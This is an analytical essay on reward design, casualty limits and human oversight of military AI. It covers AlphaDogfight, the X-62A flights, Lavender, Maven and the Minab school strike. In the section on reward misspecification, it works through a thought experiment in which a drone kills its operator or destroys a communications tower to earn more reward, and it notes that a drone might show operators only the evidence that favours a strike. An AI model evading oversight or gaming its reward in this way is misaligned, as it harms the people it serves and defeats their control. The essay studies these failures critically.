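| Opponent's gun | Down to −3 for being in the opponent's sights |
| Altitude | Down to −4 for flying low, with half of that lost at 1,300 feet |
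| Too close | Down to −2 for getting too near while chasing from behind |

Two other policies specialised in shooting. Their rewards kept the two gun terms and the altitude term, but had no terms for closure or for getting too close. A penalty for pointing away from the opponent, whichever way the opponent was facing, replaced the term for relative position. Pope and colleagues report that these policies learned to attack from every side, including head on.

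The equations show why. At a distance of 2,000 feet that isn't changing, they give these rewards per step for control zone and for the more cautious of the two shooters:

| Position | Control zone | Cautious shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | +4 | +3 |
| Pointing at the opponent's side | +3 | +3 |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| Both pointing 90 degrees away, neither able to shoot | −0.25 | −0.73 |

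Facing the opponent head on is worse than turning away for control zone, but better for the shooter. Changing the position term was enough to produce this difference, without an engineer having to write "attack head on". A second, aggressive shooter received twice as much reward for a shot from 1,000 feet as for one from 2,900, which also encouraged it to get close.

A further policy chose between these three ten times a second. It could gain 5 points per step for a shot with its own gun and lose 4 for low altitude, so holding a shot at 1,200 feet still earned it about 1 point per step. The contest rules allowed this, although falling below 1,000 feet would have ended the fight. The example shows that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

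*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later air-combat design with a stricter penalty for leaving the permitted area. An agent that shoots down two opponents and then crosses the boundary ends with a negative score. An agent with enough kills could still cross and end with a positive score, unless the penalty exceeds the total reward it could earn.

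### AlphaDogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials from 2019 to 2020 to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran them. Eight teams built agents to fly simulated F-16s. The agents first fought opponents the laboratory had programmed, then each other. In the final event in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 weapons-school graduate, call sign "Banger". Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of that school 5–0.

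Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. US pilots in training must normally stay at least 500 feet apart and may not face off directly. These rules prevent accidents and also make sense in combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

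The Lockheed Martin equations don't show what Heron's agent learned from, but both agents competed under the same scoring. Damage depended on aim and distance, regardless of the direction of attack, and the rules that Pope and colleagues list include no deduction for a near-collision. Heron's agent therefore did what the contest rewarded. Whether this was a fault depends on payoffs the contest left out. A 100-foot pass is unacceptable in an exercise with a crewed opponent, but in a war a government might accept the risk if its own aircraft is cheap and uncrewed.

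The 5–0 result is also weaker evidence about real combat than it appears. The agents received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic, and the pilot flew with a virtual-reality headset. In the last fight he survived longer by manoeuvring out of the plane of the attack, so he may have been starting to learn to counter it. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main form of air combat. A reward function for such combat would need terms for missiles, sensors and uncertain identification, which a gun duel with perfect information doesn't require.

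### The X-62A flights

DARPA next tested the software in a real aircraft, the X-62A (also called VISTA), a modified F-16 that a computer can fly. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights under AI control to early December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the programme had flown 21 test flights by September 2023, and that the X-62A flew against a crewed aircraft that month.

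FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes a dogfight between the AI-controlled X-62A and a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. Two pilots sat in the X-62A for safety, and engineers updated the software overnight for the next morning's flight. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over and that the Air Force did not disclose who won.

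The Debrief quotes James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying there were "no violations of the training rules". That is a clear improvement on passing within 100 feet of a simulated opponent. But he also said the aircraft's safety features allowed the team to take more technical risk, so the agents, the safety system and the test team all contributed to the result.

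The tests left out much of what makes combat difficult. Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A's agents did not have to use real sensors or face an uncooperative adversary. An agent needs to know where the other aircraft is to keep a minimum distance from it, and these agents received the opponent's state directly, in fewer than 100 numbers. Real sensors can produce megabits of data every second and may show threats that aren't there.

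### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. According to FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype* (2026), the priority for the first generation is air-to-air combat, with ground attack and electronic warfare to follow in later versions.

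In July 2026, the Anduril YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The Air Force had signed the first production contracts the month before, and its 2027 budget request includes $2.37 billion for the CCA programme. The General Atomics YFQ-42A made a similar shot, according to a report published on 1 December (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

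The Air Force is also testing how crews would use these jets. In one exercise, crews refuelled, armed and relaunched YFQ-44As, which also flew with crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the jets would join Emerald Flag, a much larger exercise.

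The Air Force's stated policy is that a human operator decides on every weapon release. The software may still make choices that lead up to a release, such as how close to fly and how much to risk the aircraft for a better position. These choices limit which shots the operator can approve. If engineers train this behaviour with a reward function, the function's values will affect the operator's options.

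### When the reward leaves something out

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward function scores and what its designers want. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is prone to it, because an agent can collect the intermediate rewards through behaviour that nobody intended. The laboratory instead trained its best agents mostly with a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and gradually approaches the real one. This avoids some of the intermediate rewards, but the final score can still leave out something important. An interceptor formula can have the same fault if it counts only A and B, because it then assigns no value to a village where debris from an intercepted missile might land.

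The best-known military illustration is a thought experiment. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that was rewarded in training for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. When its operator refused permission for a strike, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton presented this as a simulated test, and the story spread widely. He later said that he "mis-spoke" and that nobody had run such a simulation, as TWZ's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* reports. The Air Force also denied that the simulation took place.

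The logic can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and finds ten sites, but its operator forbids three of the strikes. Obeying earns 70 points, while attacking the operator and then striking every site earns 100. A 20-point penalty for attacking the operator lowers the second total to 80, still more than obeying earns. A 50-point penalty lowers it to 50, so obeying earns more, but destroying the tower and then striking every site still earns 100 because the penalty doesn't cover the tower.

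If only approved strikes earned points, the drone would gain nothing by silencing its operator, though it might gain by showing the operator only the evidence that favours a strike. Hamilton's scenario could happen only if the simulator allowed the drone to silence its operator and the drone discovered during training that doing so raised its score. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, but how plausible it is depends on details that a thought experiment can leave out.

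### Constraints, testing and demonstrations

TWZ asked why designers would deduct points from such a drone for attacking its own side instead of blocking such attacks entirely. A hard constraint blocks a forbidden action however many points it would earn. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A. Engineers gave the system a model of how the aircraft moves, the limits it had to stay within, and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. The system continually calculates whether the backup manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft within those limits. As the margin shrinks, it blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre and, if necessary, replaces them.

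In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human flew the aircraft in every test. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related method to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

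Hard constraints work well for altitude because the aircraft can measure it. A rule against shooting at friendly aircraft is much harder to guarantee, since the system first has to recognise a friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crews of 2003 could not always do that. Constraints can also conflict with the mission. If an aircraft's best escape from an enemy missile is below the minimum altitude, the constraint may prevent that escape, so whoever sets the limit has to decide beforehand whether it applies in that situation.

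Testing can find faults that nobody anticipated. Experts on Pope's team watched recordings of the agent's fights, and the engineers revised the reward functions until they were satisfied with its behaviour. The team also found a fault that reading the reward function alone would not have revealed. The same agent, given the same inputs, could win on one type of graphics processor and lose on another. Its outputs differed by only about one part in a million, but at 50 actions a second the differences added up. The engineers then rounded the numbers during training.

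Live flights can also reveal differences between the simulator and the real aircraft, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The X-62A's safety system allows a revised agent to fly within hours. But frequent revision makes earlier results less informative about the current agent, and Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Even if the same agent had made every flight, a record without violations would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 13% per flight. The flights could also cover only situations that somebody had thought to set up.

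Engineers can also avoid writing some of the reward by training the agent on recordings of human pilots. In behavioural cloning, one of two ways to do this that Search distinguishes, the agent copies what the pilots did. It would probably pick up their habit of staying 500 feet away without anyone having to include it in the reward. But it would also copy their mistakes, as a system trained on commanders' choices might. According to Search, imitation can make an agent's behaviour easier to interpret, while reinforcement learning typically prepares it for a wider range of situations.

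The other way is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function the pilots were implicitly following. But several reward functions may fit the same behaviour. A pilot may keep 500 feet away to obey a training rule, to avoid debris or to stay alive. With nobody aboard, the last reason no longer applies but the other two might, and the recordings alone may not show how much weight the pilot gave each. The engineers would have to ask the pilots, or get a commander to decide how heavily the reward function should penalise losing the aircraft.

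## Casualty limits and target approval at high volume

Commanders who plan strikes on ground targets have to decide how many civilian deaths they will accept. Some armed forces settle part of this in advance with a casualty limit, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or can't go ahead. One limit may then apply to thousands of strikes, so its effect depends on how quickly planners and their software can propose targets.

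### How officers approve a strike

Planners first check that the rules of engagement allow strikes on that category of target and that the target is not on a no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals. The target then has to meet an identification standard, for example confirmation from two separate kinds of intelligence. Next, planners estimate how many civilians the strike would kill and compare the estimate with the casualty limit to determine how senior the approving officer has to be.

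Suppose a colonel may approve strikes with up to 5 expected civilian deaths, a general may approve up to 20, and the defence minister decides on anything higher. A planner wants to bomb a weapons store beside a block of flats where 60 people sleep. If the bomb would kill 15% of them, the expected death toll is 9, so the general has to decide. A smaller bomb that would kill 5% reduces the toll to 3. Dropping the original bomb at noon, when only 20 people are at home, also reduces it to 3. The colonel could approve either option.

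The US Joint Chiefs of Staff published a method for estimating and limiting civilian harm from strikes in 2009. Planners first ask whether they have positively identified the target, whether any civilians or protected buildings are close enough for the weapon to harm them, and whether another weapon or method would reduce that harm. If civilians are still at risk, they estimate casualties from the typical number of people in each kind of building by day and by night. Finally, they ask whether the harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and whether someone more senior must decide.

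Planners identify a target before they estimate casualties, so the estimate normally assumes the identification is correct. A casualty limit therefore gives little protection against a confident misidentification. If the weapons store is really a shelter with 150 people inside, a planner who is sure it is a weapons store will count only the neighbours. If the planner allowed even a 5% chance that it is a shelter and that everyone inside would die, the estimate would rise by 7.5 expected deaths, which is more than the colonel may accept.

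### A limit compared with weighing each strike

Someone who weighed each strike separately would approve it only if:

Military gain > cost assigned to one civilian death × expected civilian deaths

A casualty limit is a cruder payoff, because military gain does not appear in it. Below the limit, an extra expected death makes no difference to who can approve the strike, and the first one above it makes all the difference. In this invented example, each civilian death costs 2 points and the colonel's limit is 5 deaths:

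| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Military gain | Gain minus cost | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor radio relay | 4 | 3 | −5 | Colonel may approve |
| Headquarters directing an offensive | 4 | 40 | +32 | Colonel may approve |
| Rocket launcher about to fire on a town | 8 | 60 | +44 | Needs the general |

The relay and the headquarters have the same expected deaths, so the limit applies to them in the same way, although destroying the headquarters is worth more than 13 times as much. The launcher is the most valuable target, but it is the only one the colonel can't approve, and it may fire while the request goes to the general. The limit doesn't compare expected deaths with military gain. The legal rule of proportionality still requires that comparison, and an officer can still refuse a strike that is within the limit.

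A force can account for military value by setting higher casualty limits for more important targets. If it accepts up to 20 civilian deaths to kill an ordinary fighter and up to 100 to kill a commander, and values each civilian life equally, its limits imply that it values a commander about as much as five fighters.

An expected number also doesn't show how uncertain the result is. Four expected deaths might mean four people who will almost certainly die, or a 10% chance of killing 40. A government that fears one catastrophic strike more than many small ones would want a separate rule for strikes like the second.

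Some harms from a strike are hard to express as deaths. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes a hypothetical commander who is responsible for scores of coalition deaths and is hiding in a crowded district. The casualty estimate is within the threshold, but he is talking to a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end those talks. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A formula could in principle count the collapse of the talks against the strike, but somebody would have to enter it, and few of the people maintaining a target list would know about a secret channel.

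DeWees and colleagues would include bystanders' lives in the point values that commanders set. The system could then weigh civilian deaths against each target's value, and so treat a headquarters differently from a radio relay. A commander would also have to record how many civilian deaths a relay is worth, which a casualty limit does not require.

### Limits in US operations since 2003

The US government usually keeps its casualty limits secret, so most of the public evidence comes from officials who spoke later or anonymously. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than about 30 civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said afterwards that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The limit may still have led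 planners to redesign or drop other strikes.

Marc Garlasco, who then led the Pentagon's work on high-value targets, later said that about 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders killed none of the intended men but killed at least a couple of hundred civilians. A casualty limit doesn't account for a strike's chance of success. If a strike on the headquarters in the table had a 10% chance of succeeding, its expected gain would fall from 40 to 4, but the colonel could still approve it.

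Later rules were often tighter. In Afghanistan in 2009, General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses because he believed that civilian deaths were losing the war. President Barack Obama's 2013 guidance for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured, effectively a limit of zero. USA Today reported in 2016, citing unnamed defence officials, that commanders fighting Islamic State could accept up to 10 civilian deaths in some areas. These limits ranged from zero to about 30 over 13 years, more because of differences in politics and strategy than because weapons improved.

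A strict casualty limit did not prevent a US drone strike from killing ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul in August 2021. The analysts believed they were watching a man with a car bomb, but he was an aid worker.

### Gaza from October 2023

Most of the detailed claims about Israel's casualty limits in Gaza come from anonymous sources. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described an AI-based system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the officers' claims were unverified.

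According to the investigation, Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and the number of targets depended on the threshold the army chose. Choosing that threshold meant deciding in advance how many mistakes were acceptable. The officers said a check had found errors in about 10% of cases. If so, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

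Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024) repeats the officers' claim that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative in the early weeks of the war. The alleged figure for a senior commander was more than 100. The Washington Times (2024) quotes one source who said he and his colleagues typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. According to the investigation, they used that time mainly to check that the target was a man.

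Two other systems fed into the same process. Habsora (the Gospel) proposed buildings to bomb. The Conversation cites a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a man on Lavender's list had gone home, often to his family. With a casualty limit of 15 or 20, an officer could approve a strike on the house instead of waiting for him to leave, as a limit of zero would have required. The limit therefore influenced where the army attacked as well as whether it did.

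The text in the AI Incident Database also describes inaccurate automated counts of the civilians in each house. The software reportedly took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share thought to have left the neighbourhood. A house with ten residents in a half-empty district would therefore count as five people. If 20 displaced relatives had moved in, the true number might be 25, and a strike that appeared well within a limit of 15 would exceed it.

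The Israeli military disputes most of this. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military as saying that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and reports that it rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The military also said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers assessed expected harm and military advantage for each strike rather than by category. If that is accurate, there was no blanket permission for 15 or 20 civilian deaths. But a requirement to examine each target doesn't show how long analysts spent on each one or how often they rejected a target.

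A New York Times investigation in December 2024 added support for the alleged limits. It drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, many of them anonymous, and described an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, whereas the limit had rarely reached 10 in earlier fighting. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said they were lawful. The higher limit has better support than the claim about 20-second reviews, which comes only from the unnamed officers.

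If the reviews really were that short, the enemy did not force the army to work that fast. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Fifty officers working eight-hour shifts could finish the longer review in about a month. That would have been a large but feasible task for an army that had just called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, though the delay might have let some men escape.

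### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States used AI in targeting on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence in one program.

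Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and accounts differ on how much of this work it did. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Admiral Brad Cooper, who had earlier described the Red Sea deadlines and now headed US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

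On the first morning of the campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children. Iranian officials have given higher totals. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) showed that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's target code still labelled the building as military when the agency passed it to Central Command. People briefed on the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry said officers had used this outdated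 information to create the coordinates.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the note was in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence in its military classification remained high throughout. As with the Patriot crews in 2003, their agreement was weak evidence that the classification was correct if they were all relying on the same record.

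None of these accounts gives the casualty limit for the strike or the planners' estimate of civilian deaths. But even a limit of zero might not have saved the pupils, because planners who thought they were attacking a naval building would have had no reason to include them in the estimate.

### What part AI played

The Pentagon has published no findings on the Minab strike, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved in late October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials had considered the inquiry all but complete for months. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but that was his own assessment.

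In March, officials speaking unofficially told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed. They thought the base was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them. Albergotti adds that an internet search could have prevented the attack.

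Bloomberg's later sources, also unnamed, described a larger role for AI. They said Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day and some Central Command staff had trusted the system too much. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

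These accounts are compatible, since people may have created the wrong record and others may have checked it less carefully because they expected software to do so. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. AI would then have contributed to the failure even if it didn't originally identify the school as a target. This explanation is unconfirmed because it relies on anonymous sources describing an unpublished inquiry.

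Old data caused similar errors before anyone used AI for targeting. In 1999, the CIA gave the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In Minab, too, the identification was a stored prediction from years earlier, and deciding in advance to attack naval facilities didn't help once that prediction was out of date.

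Speed may have mattered because it left less time to discover this. Bloomberg's sources said planners had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days because of an order for an overwhelming opening assault. Central Command had also reportedly cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school. If "days" means three 12-hour days, one person could have spent about two minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and ten people splitting the targets could have spent more than 20 minutes on each. Analysts could also have checked the building at any time in the preceding years.

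On 16 September 2026, the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on AI targeting in Washington. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval alone was enough to keep control of AI-supported decisions. Separately, three senior senators asked the inspectors general, internal watchdogs, to investigate Minab and another reported AI failure. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

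After the strike, Palantir reportedly built tools to look for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that reviewers had missed. War on the Rocks similarly proposes an AI system that challenges each recommendation before a commander approves it. Checking targets this way seems a better use of speed than producing a longer list, as long as the software uses fresh imagery and public information, because a check against only the old database would repeat its errors.

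### Restraint, quotas and judgment on the spot

Supporters of advance limits value consistency most. Without a limit, one officer might accept ten civilian deaths to destroy a radio relay and another might refuse to accept any. A limit applies even to an officer who has just lost friends and might otherwise approve a strike in anger. It also makes responsibility easier to trace, because someone senior chose the number. DeWees and colleagues argue that ethical responsibility for a machine-aided decision lies with the person whose stated trade-offs it follows.

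Gaza weakens the argument about restraint. If the reporting on the order of 7 October is right, Israeli commanders raised the limit within hours of a massacre, when they were under the greatest stress, and every officer below them then worked under the higher limit. A limit can protect against decisions made in anger only if the people who are angry can't quickly change it, for example because a civilian minister has to wait several days before a higher number takes effect. A government under attack may not accept such a delay.

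Accountability for the Minab strike has also been poor. More than 120 days afterward, Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting of it. When a strike's expected casualties are within the limit but the target has been misidentified, the person who set the limit can blame the data, and the people who maintained the data can say they did not approve the strike.

Critics also fear that officers will treat a ceiling as a quota. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who commented on the Israeli rules for the New York Times investigation, saw this danger in an order of 8 October 2023 that let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Even officers who don't try to reach the limit may stop looking for ways to endanger fewer civilians. In the example of the weapons store, a colonel with a limit of 5 has to find a smaller bomb or attack at noon. With a limit of 20, the colonel can approve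 the original plan, which is likely to kill six more people.

Faster nomination multiplies these effects. If strikes kill an average of three civilians each, 20 strikes kill 60 people a day and 200 strikes kill 600, even if no strike exceeds a limit of 5. The later targets are also likely to be worth less, since planners usually attack the most important ones first. A limit that seemed reasonable when analysts could find only a few valuable targets may permit far more deaths relative to the military gain once software can find hundreds of minor ones. Commanders would have to lower the limit as the list grew to prevent that ratio from rising.

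A limit on total deaths would deal with this more directly. If planners could accept only 60 expected deaths a day, they would have to choose the strikes with the greatest gain per death, and they probably wouldn't strike the radio relay. The reported Israeli daily limit might have worked this way, despite the danger Schmitt saw, but commanders removed it after two days.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for leaving the decision to a person at the scene. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that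 he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

Ramos thinks that AI might have prevented the mistake by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he opposes letting a machine decide to kill in close ground combat. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On a wartime street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, wounded or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer intent from the whole scene. Ramos doubts that more data or computing power would enable a machine to do this.

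His own case supports only part of this. He knew he did not want to shoot Rangers, so his error was one of prediction, and better software might have corrected it. The case also shows that a capable person can misjudge badly on the spot when tired and when every report points the same way. The child by the road is a stronger example, because a soldier there must decide how much danger to accept before firing on somebody who may be harmless. A casualty limit doesn't settle that, and a fixed identification standard may be too strict on some streets and too loose on others.

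Taking responsibility at once, as Ramos did, is also easier when one person made the decision and saw the result. The people who approved the Minab target were far from the school and relied on a record that others had made. Applying Ramos's idea there would have required someone to recheck the building shortly before launch, with enough time to do it properly and the authority to remove the building from the target list.

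## What a human supervisor can add in seconds or minutes

A supervisor might recheck a building shortly before launch, or watch an automatic air-defence system and stop it from firing at the wrong aircraft. In both cases, the supervisor must complete five steps in order, and a supervisor who fails at any step won't prevent the mistake.

| Step | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
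| Notice that the system is about to act | An alert, and enough attention to see it | The alert is one of dozens on the screen |
| Understand what it will do | Knowledge of its mode and its logic | The person thinks a launcher is only getting ready |
| Form a doubt | A sense of what a mistake would look like | The system has been right for months |
| Find evidence | Time, and a source that doesn't share the system's data | Everyone is looking at the same false track |
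| Intervene | A working control and the authority to use it | The enemy has jammed the link |

If a person must complete five independent steps to stop a wrong shot, and has a 90% chance of completing each one, they will stop about 59% of wrong shots. At 80% per step, they will stop about a third.

Finding evidence usually takes longest. Suppose that noticing a problem takes 2 seconds, understanding and doubting take 4 seconds each, radioing another unit for evidence takes 30, and pressing the abort button takes 2. These add up to 42 seconds, which fits into the minute or so that the Patriot crew had before it shot down the British Tornado, although that crew had hardly anyone to call. With 14 seconds, a person could do everything except make the call, so they could still veto the shot, but without the evidence to confirm their doubt.

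A supervisor's veto can therefore be a formality. US air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Patriot's automatic mode makes this worse because operators can influence an engagement at only a few points. A pilot directing several drones might have a similar problem. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises the concern, though not as a finding, that a pilot who is rapidly given a list of targets in combat could overlook the one that is a civilian aircraft.

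### Long quiet watches

Hawley's inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns began with an email from a general, who asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks this is unrealistic. Sustained attention is hard mental work, and operators skip checks they would otherwise make after the machine has worked correctly for a long time. When something abnormal happens, people who have only been monitoring are slower to notice it and slower to take control, because they first have to work out what the system has been doing. If they have only a minute to respond, this delay may use up much of it.

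Human supervisors also lose skill over months and years. Pilots who rely too much on automatic flight controls get worse at flying by hand, and Hawley expects the same of anyone who mostly watches an automated system. Automation handles the routine cases people used to practise on and leaves them the unusual ones. Operators also need deep knowledge of the control logic to intervene well, so automation often increases the training they need. Simulators help only up to a point, because the extreme situations where a skilled person matters most are also the hardest to train for.

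The Army's training made the problem worse. Before 2003, the Army held that crews should trust Patriot without question. Instructors concentrated on certifying crews for the duty roster, and the Army's board of inquiry later criticised them for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley observes that operators trained this way fail, as the software does, on cases that nobody rehearsed. The Army then routinely moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient.

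All this is based on long observation and a close study of two incidents, so it can't show how much each cause contributed. But Hawley set out most of these warnings in a 1992 working paper, eleven years before the shootdowns, so they are not just hindsight.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing. The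 advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that fades with experience. But these figures include switches from wrong answers to right ones, so they are not error rates. People also switched after advice from a human analyst, who persuaded more of them than the AI did when both were described as thoroughly tested.

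Switching was about 3 percentage points higher in the harder rounds. These rounds allowed less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to time pressure.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

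| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted share of trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, but the reason is unclear. They receive training in AI, yet people's background in AI had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for which group they were in. The cadets also took the survey three years later, came from one country instead of nine, and had volunteered for a little course credit. They paid more attention to how good the adviser was supposed to be, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, whereas the matched public barely distinguished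 between the two.

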